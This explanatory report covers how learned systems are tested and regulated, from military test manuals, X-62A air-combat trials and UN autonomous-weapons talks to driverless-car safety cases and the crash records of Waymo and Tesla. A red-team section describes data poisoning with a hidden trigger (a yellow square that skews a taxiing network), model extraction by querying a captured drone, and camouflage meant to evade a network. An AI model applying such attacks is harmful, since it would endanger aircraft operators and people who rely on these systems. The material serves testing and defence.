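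The manual separates four sets of data. Developers train the model on one set and tune it on another. They give the testers a third set so both can measure the finished model the same way. The testers withhold the fourth, the independent test set, which must share no examples with the others. It must represent real operations, allow for false or erroneous inputs, and include examples unlike the training data.

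Withholding the data stops a developer from tuning the network until it passes, which was EASA's concern about reused test sets. It also makes environment shift an explicit part of the test. However, the testers choose which unfamiliar examples to include. If they add snow and smoke but not fresh sealant beside the centreline, the result provides little evidence of how the network handles sealant. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the operational environment. It sets no pass mark for either measure, and the two can conflict because the images least like the training data may also be the least realistic.

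Testers must also evaluate how well users can "predict and interpret" the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. This form of predictability concerns a supervisor's expectations and requires tests with people. A pilot who knows that the taxiing network drifts left at runway crossings can prepare for the error, even if the network's average accuracy is poor. Testers must also assess whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

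After a system is fielded, test organisations must still make it possible to detect drift in the data promptly and to disengage the system or return to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version helps if an update caused the problem, but it helps much less if the enemy has changed tactics, because the earlier version has never encountered the new tactics either.

### What military red teams test

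The manual's live fire tests examine survivability and lethality. For a learned system, they must include several kinds of attack that a red team, which plays the enemy, could carry out. Data poisoning corrupts training or test data. Interrogation queries the system to learn about it, and extraction retrieves specific information from its data. Evasion deceives the system during operation, for example with camouflage designed to make a network misread an image.

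An enemy could combine these attacks by capturing a drone, feeding it thousands of images, recording its outputs and training a copy that behaves much like the original. The enemy could then search for camouflage that works by testing it on the copy as often as they liked.

Even a withheld test set can fail to detect poisoned training data. Suppose a saboteur adds images of a yellow square beside the centreline to the taxiing network's training data and mislabels each one by two metres. The network may learn to make that error whenever such a square appears and remain accurate otherwise. An independent test set without yellow squares would not reveal the problem. Red teams therefore need access to the training data and its history, as well as to the finished aircraft. The manual instructs test organisations to seek this access through the developer's contract.

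Red teams also attack the equipment around the network. They may jam the radio link, falsify satellite positions or try to enter the software through a maintenance computer. The directive requires repeated cyber tests for this reason. Success against one red team is limited evidence, because the failure rate can change as an enemy adapts. The most useful result is often a specific weakness that the developer can fix or that operators can learn to avoid.

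### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. The services' own test agencies carry out most of the tests, so operational testing continued after the cut. But the office now has fewer people to check that programmes use withheld data sets, test attacks on models and monitor systems after fielding, all of which the manual had added just before the cut.

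President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on 5 June 2026. The memorandum gave the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, 90 days to issue the update and required a review every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how the order put a relatively obscure document at the centre of an argument in Washington about whether the military has adequate safeguards for AI.

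The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions", and robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. For example, a taxiing network that never fails in daylight could be reliable for daylight use but not robust to darkness. The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security.

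In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that the update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons should tighten its definitions, because people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The definition affects how much scrutiny a weapon receives. A drone that homes in on a particular group of tanks selected by an operator is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the operator instead tells it to find any tank of a certain model, it counts as autonomous under the directive, because a model of tank is not a specific target group.

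Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill on 10 June with a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. The bill emphasises human judgment and ultimate human responsibility but also urges the defence department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

### The British approach

The United Kingdom's equivalent policy is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, from November 2024. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, contrasts the British standard of "appropriate human oversight" with the American standard of appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The wider British policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, uses the term "meaningful human control", exercised through human involvement that suits the context.

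JSP 936 applies to AI across British defence, whereas Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons. The American directive would therefore not cover an unarmed taxiing system, although the American test manual still could. The British policy puts more emphasis on managing ethical and other risks throughout a system's life and on naming the people responsible for them. The American directive is more specific about adaptive enemies and about which changes require a new senior review. Neither policy sets a numerical failure rate for a learned controller.

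### The X-62A air-combat trials

The best-known military flight trials of learned controllers used the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later carried Guardrails. The trials were part of Air Combat Evolution, a DARPA programme run with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) is the official account. The teams installed the first learned agents in late 2022, and in September 2023 an agent flew the X-62A in a dogfight (air combat within visual range) against an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

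The team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights. They established that defensive manoeuvres were safe before moving on to offensive ones. In the last stage, the two aircraft flew nose to nose and came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, just over a second from meeting if that was their closing speed.

Safety pilots on board could disconnect the learned agent at any time, but never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft also had a separate protection system that, according to The Air Current, dates from the late 1990s and monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The Air Force upgraded the X-62A's computers in 2022 to run learned models, but left the safety trips unchanged.

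This is a form of the Simplex architecture, with a human as the final backup, so the team could change the agent quickly without verifying the safety trips again. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every test had counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flight in an F-16. He also said that when a trip occurs, the situation still seems from the cockpit to be getting worse at first, and then slowly improves.

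The trials are strong evidence that a test organisation can experiment safely with learned controllers in fast, close manoeuvres, but they provide much less evidence about the controllers. Even if all 21 flights had used the same software, having no failures would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 13% per flight. The software changed repeatedly, so the evidence for any single version is weaker still. Pilots did not use their switch, but neither account reports how often the automatic trips intervened.

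The combat was simulated, and the opponent was a colleague who wanted everyone to land safely. A real enemy would fire weapons, use decoys and jam the sensors. The safety trips detect dangers to the aircraft and would not catch a learned agent choosing the wrong target. An uncrewed fighter would also need another backup, because no pilot would be on board to take over after a trip. The Air Force Research Laboratory's version of Kohler's account describes the X-62A as a way to explore new behaviour rapidly, with uncrewed test flights for "final validation".

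### Hazards of a learned wingman

Before a flight test, engineers can look for ways the learned controller, the protection system and the people might together cause an accident. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed a formation-flying autopilot meant for a hypothetical test called Have Leash, on either the X-62A or a specially equipped Learjet. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning would bring the test aircraft into position behind the lead aircraft.

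The method starts with losses, such as an injury or a damaged aircraft, and works back to six hazards that could lead to them. It then examines each command that one part of the system gives to another. A command can be unsafe if it is given in the wrong situation, not given when needed, given too early or too late, or continued for the wrong length of time. Examining commands this way can reveal how an accident could happen even when every component works as designed.

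Have Leash would have three layers of protection. A barrier-based filter would keep the aircraft apart and inside the test area, the aircraft's own safety trips would enforce limits on quantities such as speed and load, and a safety pilot would oversee the whole flight. These layers are not fully independent. The filter calculates the distance between the aircraft from their positions, so a loss of satellite navigation could affect both the network and the filter. The safety trips monitor the aircraft's own motion and might detect nothing wrong, which would leave only the safety pilot to prevent a collision.

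This makes it important that the pilot can see the lead aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues therefore added "soft" constraints, which the network should learn to respect but the filter does not strictly enforce. One keeps the wingman at or below the lead's altitude when the two are within 500 feet horizontally, so the pilot can keep the lead in view. Another limits the closing speed to 10 feet per second at distances between 300 and 100 feet. Crossing that zone then takes at least 20 seconds, which gives the pilot time to notice a problem.

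The planned conditions are highly favourable. The flights would take place in daylight and clear weather, with no enemy and no other traffic nearby except a photography aircraft. The lead would fly manoeuvres planned in advance. If anything unforeseen happened, the pilots would take control and end the test, and the analysis assumes that they or the ground crew would notice the problem. These conditions are reasonable for a first experiment, but an operational wingman would face bad weather, jamming and a lead pilot who manoeuvres without warning. Hobbs and colleagues state that their analysis covers only part of what an operational system would need.

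### Combat aircraft tests since 2025

More recent tests have used other aircraft. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing used Helsing's Centaur software to fly a Gripen E fighter in simulated combat beyond visual range. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and cued the pilot to fire, and a safety pilot could take over. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle between the aircraft, making the flights a modest but direct test of changed conditions.

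The US Air Force's first uncrewed fighter prototypes also flew in 2025, General Atomics' YFQ-42A in August and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. Neither has a cockpit, so neither can carry the safety pilots who made the X-62A trials low-risk. A first flight mainly tests the airframe, engine and basic flight controls, so it provides little evidence about how learned software would behave in combat.

### Predictability in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

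International law also bears on whether a weapon is predictable enough to use. A commander has to distinguish military targets from civilians and judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Both require some idea of what the weapon will do. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for 13 years and have raised predictability and reliability throughout.

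In its contributions to the talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines predictability as knowledge of how a weapon will function in any given circumstances of use, including its effects. It defines reliability as knowledge of how consistently the weapon will function as intended. A weapon that always mistakes tractors for tanks in heavy rain is unreliable in rain, but a commander who knows about the fault can predict its errors.

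In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, arguing that such weapons are likely to have indiscriminate effects. It also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest, for example by restricting where and for how long they operate. Human Rights Watch also supports a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations.

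The United States and several allies have argued that existing law, careful testing and a responsible chain of command are enough to govern autonomous weapons. International law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever the technology. In draft articles from 2023, they proposed to rule out autonomous weapons designed for attacks for which the human command using them would not be responsible. Supporters of this view also fear that a ban on unpredictable weapons would be too vague to apply, since artillery shells and human soldiers are not fully predictable either. A well-tested autonomous weapon might harm civilians less than the alternatives.

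The number of wrongful attacks depends heavily on operating conditions, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in tests a weapon mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. It would attack no civilian vehicles on a desert track with no civilian traffic, and about two on a road with 2,000 of them. A commander with these figures can make an informed decision, which supports the argument for testing and responsibility. But if the enemy starts to disguise military vehicles as civilian ones, and engineers retrain the weapon to recognise them, its error rate on real civilian vehicles might rise to one in ten, causing about 200 wrongful attacks on the same road. The commander would still be responsible for the decision, despite having based it on an outdated error rate.

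Holding people accountable after an attack is therefore no substitute for knowing beforehand how the weapon will behave. A ban on unpredictable weapons would also be difficult to apply, because this weapon was predictable until conditions changed. A workable ban would have to specify the conditions for which a state must be able to predict the weapon's effects, and require the state to stop using the weapon when it can no longer predict them.

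Support for formal negotiations grew in 2025, when 42 states jointly declared the talks' draft text a sufficient basis for them. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. In November 2026 governments agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

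## Road vehicles: the safety case and the record in service

Governments have moved faster on civilian road vehicles than on weapons. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, which do all the driving while active. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Both sets of rules rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

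### From fixed tests to an argument

Most vehicle rules specify a test. An inspector can measure a car's stopping distance or headlamp brightness, and the result hardly depends on where the owner will drive, but a driving system's behaviour depends on the scene. Suppose a rule required a car travelling at 40 km/h to stop for a dummy that steps off the kerb in daylight. A developer could train the system on that exact scene, and passing would then be weak evidence that the car would stop for a child who runs out at dusk. More test scenes would help, but a system that passes the hardest test may still fail an easier one. Showing a low death rate through road driving alone takes hundreds of millions of miles.

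A safety case combines several kinds of incomplete evidence. The developer states its claims, the evidence for each and why that evidence is enough, so an authority can question each step. The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the new rules said they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

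Relying on a safety case makes the authority's work harder. Anyone with the right instruments can check a braking distance, but judging an argument about a neural network takes specialists, and two authorities may disagree about the same safety case.

### The two UN instruments

The UN regulates automated driving systems through a Global Technical Regulation, under a 1998 international agreement, and UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, reports that both regulations apply the same technical requirements.

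According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, a manufacturer must operate a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards from development through use on the road. Internal and external auditors check these procedures periodically. The manufacturer must also describe the operational design domain, including the roads, weather, lighting and traffic.

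The manufacturer then tests the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads. Simulation can cover rare combinations of conditions, track tests show how a real vehicle brakes and steers, and public roads produce situations that nobody planned. Simulators can be inaccurate, so the manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are credible. A late amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also requires it to document the scope and limitations of each tool. If a simulator missed the effect of an unfamiliar room, as in the model-car experiment, the manufacturer could not use that simulator as evidence of how the system would behave in new surroundings.

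The safety case brings these results together, and the authority may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them. Each vehicle also carries a recorder for automated-driving data. If several cars braked late in heavy spray, for example, the manufacturer would have to report the events, add spray to its list of hazards and revise the part of the safety case that covers rain.

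Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the draft requires a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley quotes the requirement that a system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision" and notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance limits. The FAA's guidance for aircraft, by contrast, gives a number for each class of failure. Without such numbers, a road authority has to decide for itself how much evidence is enough.

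UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, but Regulation No. 185 is taking longer. The UN Secretary-General received its text on 28 July 2026, and under a notice from the United Nations (2026), member countries have six months to object. That period ends in early 2027 at the soonest, and the regulation will stand unless more than a fifth of them object. Experts are already working on changes. GlobalAutoRegs lists a deadline of October 2027 for proposed amendments and a final milestone a year later. The FIA, a motoring federation, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating the rules as "the definitive validation of this technology".

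### Approval before sale and self-certification

Under the 1958 agreement, a national authority examines and approves a vehicle type before the manufacturer sells it, and other member countries recognise the approval. The European Union's own approval rules for automated driving also cover safety management, traffic scenarios, virtual test results and the data that manufacturers must report from vehicles in use.

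In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can later investigate a suspected defect and require a recall. An approval authority that reviews the safety case could find a weakness in a driving system, such as poor performance in low sun, before any car is sold. Under self-certification, nobody outside the company has to read the safety case before sale, so the first evidence of a weakness may be a crash.

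Another weakness of approval before sale is that recognising it across borders can create an environment shift. A system tested in one country may meet different signs, markings and traffic rules in another. GlobalAutoRegs reports that when Switzerland asked which authorities had to meet certain competence requirements in Regulation No. 185, the British representative replied that only the authority granting the approval did. In comments on draft rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) says an audit is not enough to establish that a vehicle obeys another country's traffic rules. It wants real driving tests in that country, and physical checks that the vehicle recognises a border crossing and adapts.

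The US government supported the UN rules, but this does not change US law. Before the vote, NHTSA published a *Notice and Request for Comment* to inform the government's position, including any link to future domestic action. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires a convincing safety argument. When Sidley's analysis appeared in March 2026, no federal regulation specifically covered automated driving systems. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace the states' differing rules with a federal framework.

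Since 2021, a standing NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes in which automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. The order initially covered even slight contact, but in June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold closer to the one for police reports.

### Four standards for building the argument

Four standards help manufacturers build a safety case. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic parts, such as a short circuit that disables the brakes. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, either because people misuse the system in a foreseeable way or because the design cannot cope with a situation, as when a neural network fails to detect a lorry in camera images affected by glare. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for components that use AI, including guidance on their training data. UL 4600 lists the topics that the safety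 case has to address but does not set a pass mark for how well the vehicle drives.

### A safety-case fragment for low sun

Suppose a company wants to operate driverless taxis on roads with a limit of 90 km/h. One claim in its safety case might be that, when the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon, glare causes a dangerous approach to a vehicle ahead less than once in 100,000 approaches. The company supports this with three smaller claims:

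| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The network misses the vehicle ahead in fewer than 1 in 1,000 low-sun approaches | 3,000 independent approaches without a miss | A new camera, a retrained network or a city with different roads |
| A separate glare monitor fails in fewer than 1 in 100 cases of glare | 300 independent cases, all detected | Glare that affects the network and the monitor together |
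| After a warning, the taxi is slow enough to stop within the distance it can see | Track tests and braking calculations | A warning that comes only once the glare has begun |

The first two limits follow from the 3/n rule, each with 95% confidence. Their product, one failure in 100,000 approaches, is a valid limit only if the two kinds of failure are independent. If the monitor uses the same images as the network, it may fail on exactly the images in which the network misses the vehicle. In the worst case, the monitor adds no protection and the limit is one in 1,000.

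The company could measure how the monitor performs when the network has missed a vehicle. But if the network misses one vehicle in 1,000, collecting 300 such cases would take about 300,000 low-sun approaches. The company would probably have to create such cases in a simulator or by shining lamps at the camera, and then show that artificial glare affects both components as sunlight does.

The third claim depends on timing. Suppose glare reduces the distance from which the network can recognise a stopped car to 30 metres. At 90 km/h, or 25 m/s, a taxi that reacts after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 65 metres to stop. It can stop within 30 metres only at speeds up to about 16 m/s, or 58 km/h. Slowing to that speed at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes 4.5 seconds and 92 metres. A monitor that reacts to glare in the image therefore leaves the taxi travelling too fast to stop within 30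 metres for several seconds.

The company can fix this by calculating the sun's position and slowing the vehicle before the road turns towards it. The calculation would not predict reflections from glass buildings or wet roads. Assessors should therefore ask for tests with reflected sunlight, or for proof that another sensor can detect the vehicle ahead without the camera.

The company should also state in advance which events in service would reopen the claim. One such event would be an emergency stop in low sun with no warning, even if nobody was hurt. If the company decides only afterwards whether an event matters, it may be tempted to explain the event away.

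### Comparing a driverless fleet with human drivers

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, has the largest public record. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, but most of its authors work for Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published an independent comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024.

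The researchers' main difficulty was that companies had to report scratches that human drivers would never report. They first reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, since several companies may report the same one. They then removed incidents that happened on private property or under manual control, or were too trivial to count as crashes, which left 736 involving Waymo and other companies. After reading each description, they judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of these to the police. Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

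For comparison, they took police-reported crashes from the same urban areas and years. They excluded motorways from both the human crashes and the human mileage because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a reduction of 68%. In the following table, a ratio of 1 would mean that the two rates were equal:

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
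|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Ran into a vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Caused a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |

The overall reduction is far too large to be due to chance. The results for pedestrians and cyclists are uncertain because they depend on only four crashes. Waymo's cars were probably not the main cause of most of their crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged a Waymo car the primary contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in another five.

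Newer figures from Waymo cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. They show 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo counts 9 crashes that injured a cyclist, against an expected 65, and 7 that injured a pedestrian, against an expected 93. Among injury crashes between vehicles, the reduction was largest at junctions (96%) and smallest in rear-end crashes (48%).

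The company reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. If we treat the human rate as exact, a count that small is compatible with a true reduction of about 85% to 99%.

### How the benchmark affects the result

Waymo adjusts its human benchmark to reflect where its cars drive. It starts with crash and mileage data for the counties it serves, then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars travel most. For injury crashes, it also corrects for the estimated 32% that people do not report to the police.

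In San Francisco, Waymo's injury-crash rate is lower than the human rate on either benchmark, but how much lower depends heavily on which one is used. The human rate is 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's comparison and 1.27 in the IIHS study. The correction for unreported crashes, which raises a police figure by almost half, explains part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from the crowded streets where Waymo drives most and from the larger area that the IIHS study covers. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 47% below even the lower human figure, and that comparison is unfair to Waymo because its count includes minor alleged injuries.

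Neither comparison adjusts for time of day, because the human mileage data do not include it. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, which suggests that Waymo drove more on slow streets. Nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were also empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

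The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries the service prevents. The UN rules set a higher standard, that of a competent and careful driver, so a fleet could do better than the average driver and still not meet it.

### Deaths, new cities and weather

The record supports much weaker conclusions about deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in a fatal crash about once per 45 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time. Waymo had none, but we can infer almost nothing about its fatal-crash rate from this.

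Over 271.3 million miles, the same human rate would produce about six fatal crashes. Halving that rate would reduce the expected number to about three, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant finding on deaths. Although it doesn't measure deaths, the large reduction in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer of them.

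The evidence on new cities has improved. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on two crashes in roughly half a million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. In Atlanta, which the IIHS study did not cover, it reports 87% fewer over 8.6 million miles. These results suggest the system performs well after a move between large American cities with mild winters. Teoh and colleagues nevertheless warn that their results may not apply to future locations or to other companies.

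Waymo points out that none of these cities gets appreciable snow, so neither the fleet's record nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow. Two of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads, but without the number of miles driven on wet roads, nobody can calculate a crash rate for them.

Waymo's totals also combine many software versions. About four-fifths of the miles date from after 2024, so the totals mostly reflect recent versions. A problem in the newest version could still go unnoticed in the totals, which is why Waymo decides on each release using its internal safety case rather than the fleet record.

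### Tesla's driver assistance in reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver has to watch the road and take over when needed. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is no longer clear enough. This software does the same job as the glare monitor in the low-sun example.

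NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD software in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By the time it closed that phase in March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect that common conditions, such as glare and airborne material, were obscuring its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses included further crashes with a similar pattern, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

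Tesla started work on an update to its detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla said that a new way of processing camera signals removed the effect of glare. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the detection update or which cars had it.

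On 18 March 2026 NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, a more detailed investigation that can lead to a recall. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 3.2 million and adds six more incidents to examine. Nine crashes cannot establish a crash rate, especially without the number of miles driven in glare. But they are strong evidence against any claim that the monitor always gives the driver enough time, since a few counterexamples are enough to disprove it.

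### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark over a large area. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote employee to confirm what they had detected. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests delayed the answers. Some cars stopped and blocked junctions while they waited.

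A blackout puts every car in the same difficulty at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 1,000 cars requests help once every two hours and that each request takes an employee half a minute. The company needs about four employees to handle the requests. If a blackout makes each car request help every five minutes, it needs 100. A safety case that treated requests from different cars as independent would miss this problem, even if each car handled a single dark traffic signal correctly.

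Waymo suspended its service during the outage and resumed it the next day. It announced changes to its emergency procedures, as well as software that would give cars information about regional power failures so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the service, said in December that it was looking into the incident.

Crash statistics give little information about cars that block junctions. Such a car may delay an ambulance, but it appears in the statistics only if something hits it.

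### Waymo and stopped school buses

US states require drivers to stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights and extends its stop arm. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped near such a bus, then drove around its front and along its side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The Austin school district reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. Five of these cases occurred after Waymo told the district it had updated the software.

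The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools during school bus pick-up and drop-off times. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles, with a software update as the remedy. Violations continued, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, opened its own inquiry into the Austin cases.

School buses are common in American traffic, so Waymo could have anticipated the situation. The environment differed from the expected one in details such as the angle at which a car approached the bus or whether it had already stopped once. Violations recurred after a fix, which is another reason to test an update on many variants of a failure, not just the recorded cases.

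No child was injured in these incidents, so they do not change the injury rate. A safety case would need a separate claim about school buses, supported by counts of how many buses the vehicles met and how many they passed illegally.

### Developers as authors of their own safety cases

A company that writes its own safety case chooses which claims to make, which evidence to present and which objections to answer. It also wants to sell the vehicle. Even honest engineers may look harder for evidence that supports their design than for evidence against it.

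The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is a well-known warning. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed the safety case but had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork, even though another company had acted as independent adviser.

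Developers can reply that nobody else knows the system well enough to write the argument. If an authority wrote the argument itself, it would depend on the company for most of the facts and might be reluctant to criticise its own work. The UN rules let the authority question the company's argument, audit its procedures and demand more tests. This is a sensible division of work if the authority has enough specialists and is willing to refuse approval.

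Audits are less useful for hazards that nobody has thought of. Waymo says an independent audit found its remote-assistance programme in line with industry best practice. Such an audit can check training, staffing and procedures, but it would reveal the risk from a citywide blackout only if an auditor thought to ask how many cars might need help at once.

Monitoring can reveal hazards that both the company and the auditor missed, and it provides evidence from actual operating conditions. However, it relies on the company's own reports, which may be incomplete. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise omitted the dragging from its first reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA also believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may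 have led to under-reporting, which can happen even when a company does not intend to conceal crashes.

Independent researchers can check some of this, but only with better data. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and calls for better federal data collection. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report monthly mileage for each location, separately for driverless and supervised operation. They also want NHTSA to forbid companies from blacking out entire crash descriptions. They counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough that someone might have reported them to the police, but could not calculate Cruise's crash rate without comparable mileage from the company.
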